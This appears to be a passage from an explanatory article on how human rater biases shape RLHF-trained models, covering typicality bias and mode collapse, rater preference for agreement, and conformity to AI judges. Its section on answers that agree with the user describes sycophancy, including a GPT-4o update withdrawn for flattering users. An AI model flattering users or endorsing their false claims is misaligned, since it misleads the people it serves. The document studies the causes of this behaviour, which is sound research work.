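After training on human preferences, a model may keep giving the same few answers, a problem called mode collapse. It might tell the same joke about coffee five times in a row. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one cause is typicality bias, a tendency for raters to prefer familiar text. They model the reward that raters' choices imply as:

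r(x, y) = r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) + α log π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r<sub>true</sub> is how well the answer does the task. π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) is the probability that a base model, trained on ordinary text but not on ratings, would write that answer. A typical answer has a high probability. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when a rater compares two answers. If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

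The team tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's typicality with two base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

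Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more typical one may be clearer. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found a weak tendency in the other direction. In a set of crowd preferences about writing, passages that an AI judge scored as more novel had slightly better odds of being preferred (an odds ratio of 1.24, p = 0.054). Both results could be right if raters like original ideas in conventional prose.

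Experts in writing appear to have different tastes from general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing to 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI was given only instructions and examples, the odds of a trained reader preferring the human text for its writing quality were about eight to one. General readers favored the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges often said they chose a text because it flowed well or was easy to follow. After developers fine-tuned the AI on books, 62% of experts and 69% of lay judges preferred its writing, so the experts did not object to all AI text. Neither study measured typicality, so they support the theory only indirectly.

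### How training could narrow what models write

RLHF rewards high-scoring answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model. With the reward above, the best the model can do is to give answers with these probabilities:

π*(y | x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)<sup>γ</sup> exp(r<sub>true</sub>(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The number β is the strength of the penalty. If several answers are equally good, r<sub>true</sub> has no effect on the choice between them, and training raises each answer's original probability to the power γ. Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes:

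| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After training, α equal to β (γ = 2) | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| After training, α four times β (γ = 5) | 92% | 7% | 1% |

But the measured bias may be too weak to do this much. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average per token (a word or part of a word), so for answers of equal length, the estimated α must be divided by the number of tokens before it goes into γ. For a 20-token joke with α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is about 1.3, and the first joke's share rises only from 50% to 55%. With longer answers, the share would rise even less. A smaller β would strengthen the effect, but the estimate does not show that typicality bias alone could make a model repeat one joke.

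Other evidence also points to several causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu traced the loss of variety to the stage where models learn from preferences, which fits the theory. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are too varied.

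Trained models also seem to retain much of their variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking models for several answers with a probability for each produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time.

### Answers that agree with the user

Mahoney's reviewers judged methods less harshly when they liked the results, and raters may likewise prefer answers that support their views. A model trained on such choices could become sycophantic, agreeing with users when it should correct them. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an influential earlier analysis of HH-RLHF found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

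Agreement is often appropriate, though, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

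| Dataset | Who chose | Comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | 18,060 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users who had asked the question | 12,759 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 32,891 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it is for agreement with valid claims. The large figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena is the result closest to confirmation bias, because those voters had usually written the claim themselves. Crowdworkers imagining they were the user may not have shared the user's view. Unlike Mahoney's papers, the answers could differ in more than agreement, so the more agreeable ones may have been better in other ways. The study did not compare experts with lay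 raters.

Even a weak preference among raters can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. Suppose a base model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs. This implies a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by e<sup>0.2/β</sup>, so the model would agree 65% of the time if β is 0.1 and 27% of the time if β is 0.5.

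Sycophancy also has sources other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any further training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, but that episode alone does not show how much raters contributed.

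### Seeing another verdict first

Li and Aral also tested the influence of other people's opinions. Some participants were told that 65 to 95% of users had found a search result helpful, and others were told that 5 to 35% had. The figures were random, but participants shown low ones trusted the result less than those shown high ones. The participants were again members of the public judging one result, so the experiment does not show how much a paid rater would change a choice after seeing a colleague's.

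*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) includes a small check on whether seeing an AI's verdicts influences human annotators. Two annotators reviewed a model's labels for the emotions in 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70 to 80% of the time. When they labeled text without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The team went back to showing the labels. Two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out substantial conformity, and the study did not compare experts with lay annotators.

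Showing raters an AI judge's verdict before they give their own can make the judge look more accurate than it is. If a rater working alone would agree with the judge 70% of the time, but switches to the judge's verdict in a third of the disagreements after seeing it, measured agreement rises to 80%.

None of these studies tested whether people rate strategically, as reviewers might when they compete with an author. Crowdworkers usually have no answer of their own in the comparison, so they lack the incentive Cleo had to mark down Ben's paper. But a voter on a public leaderboard may want a particular company's model to win, and hiding the models' names helps only if the voter can't recognize the models from their answers.
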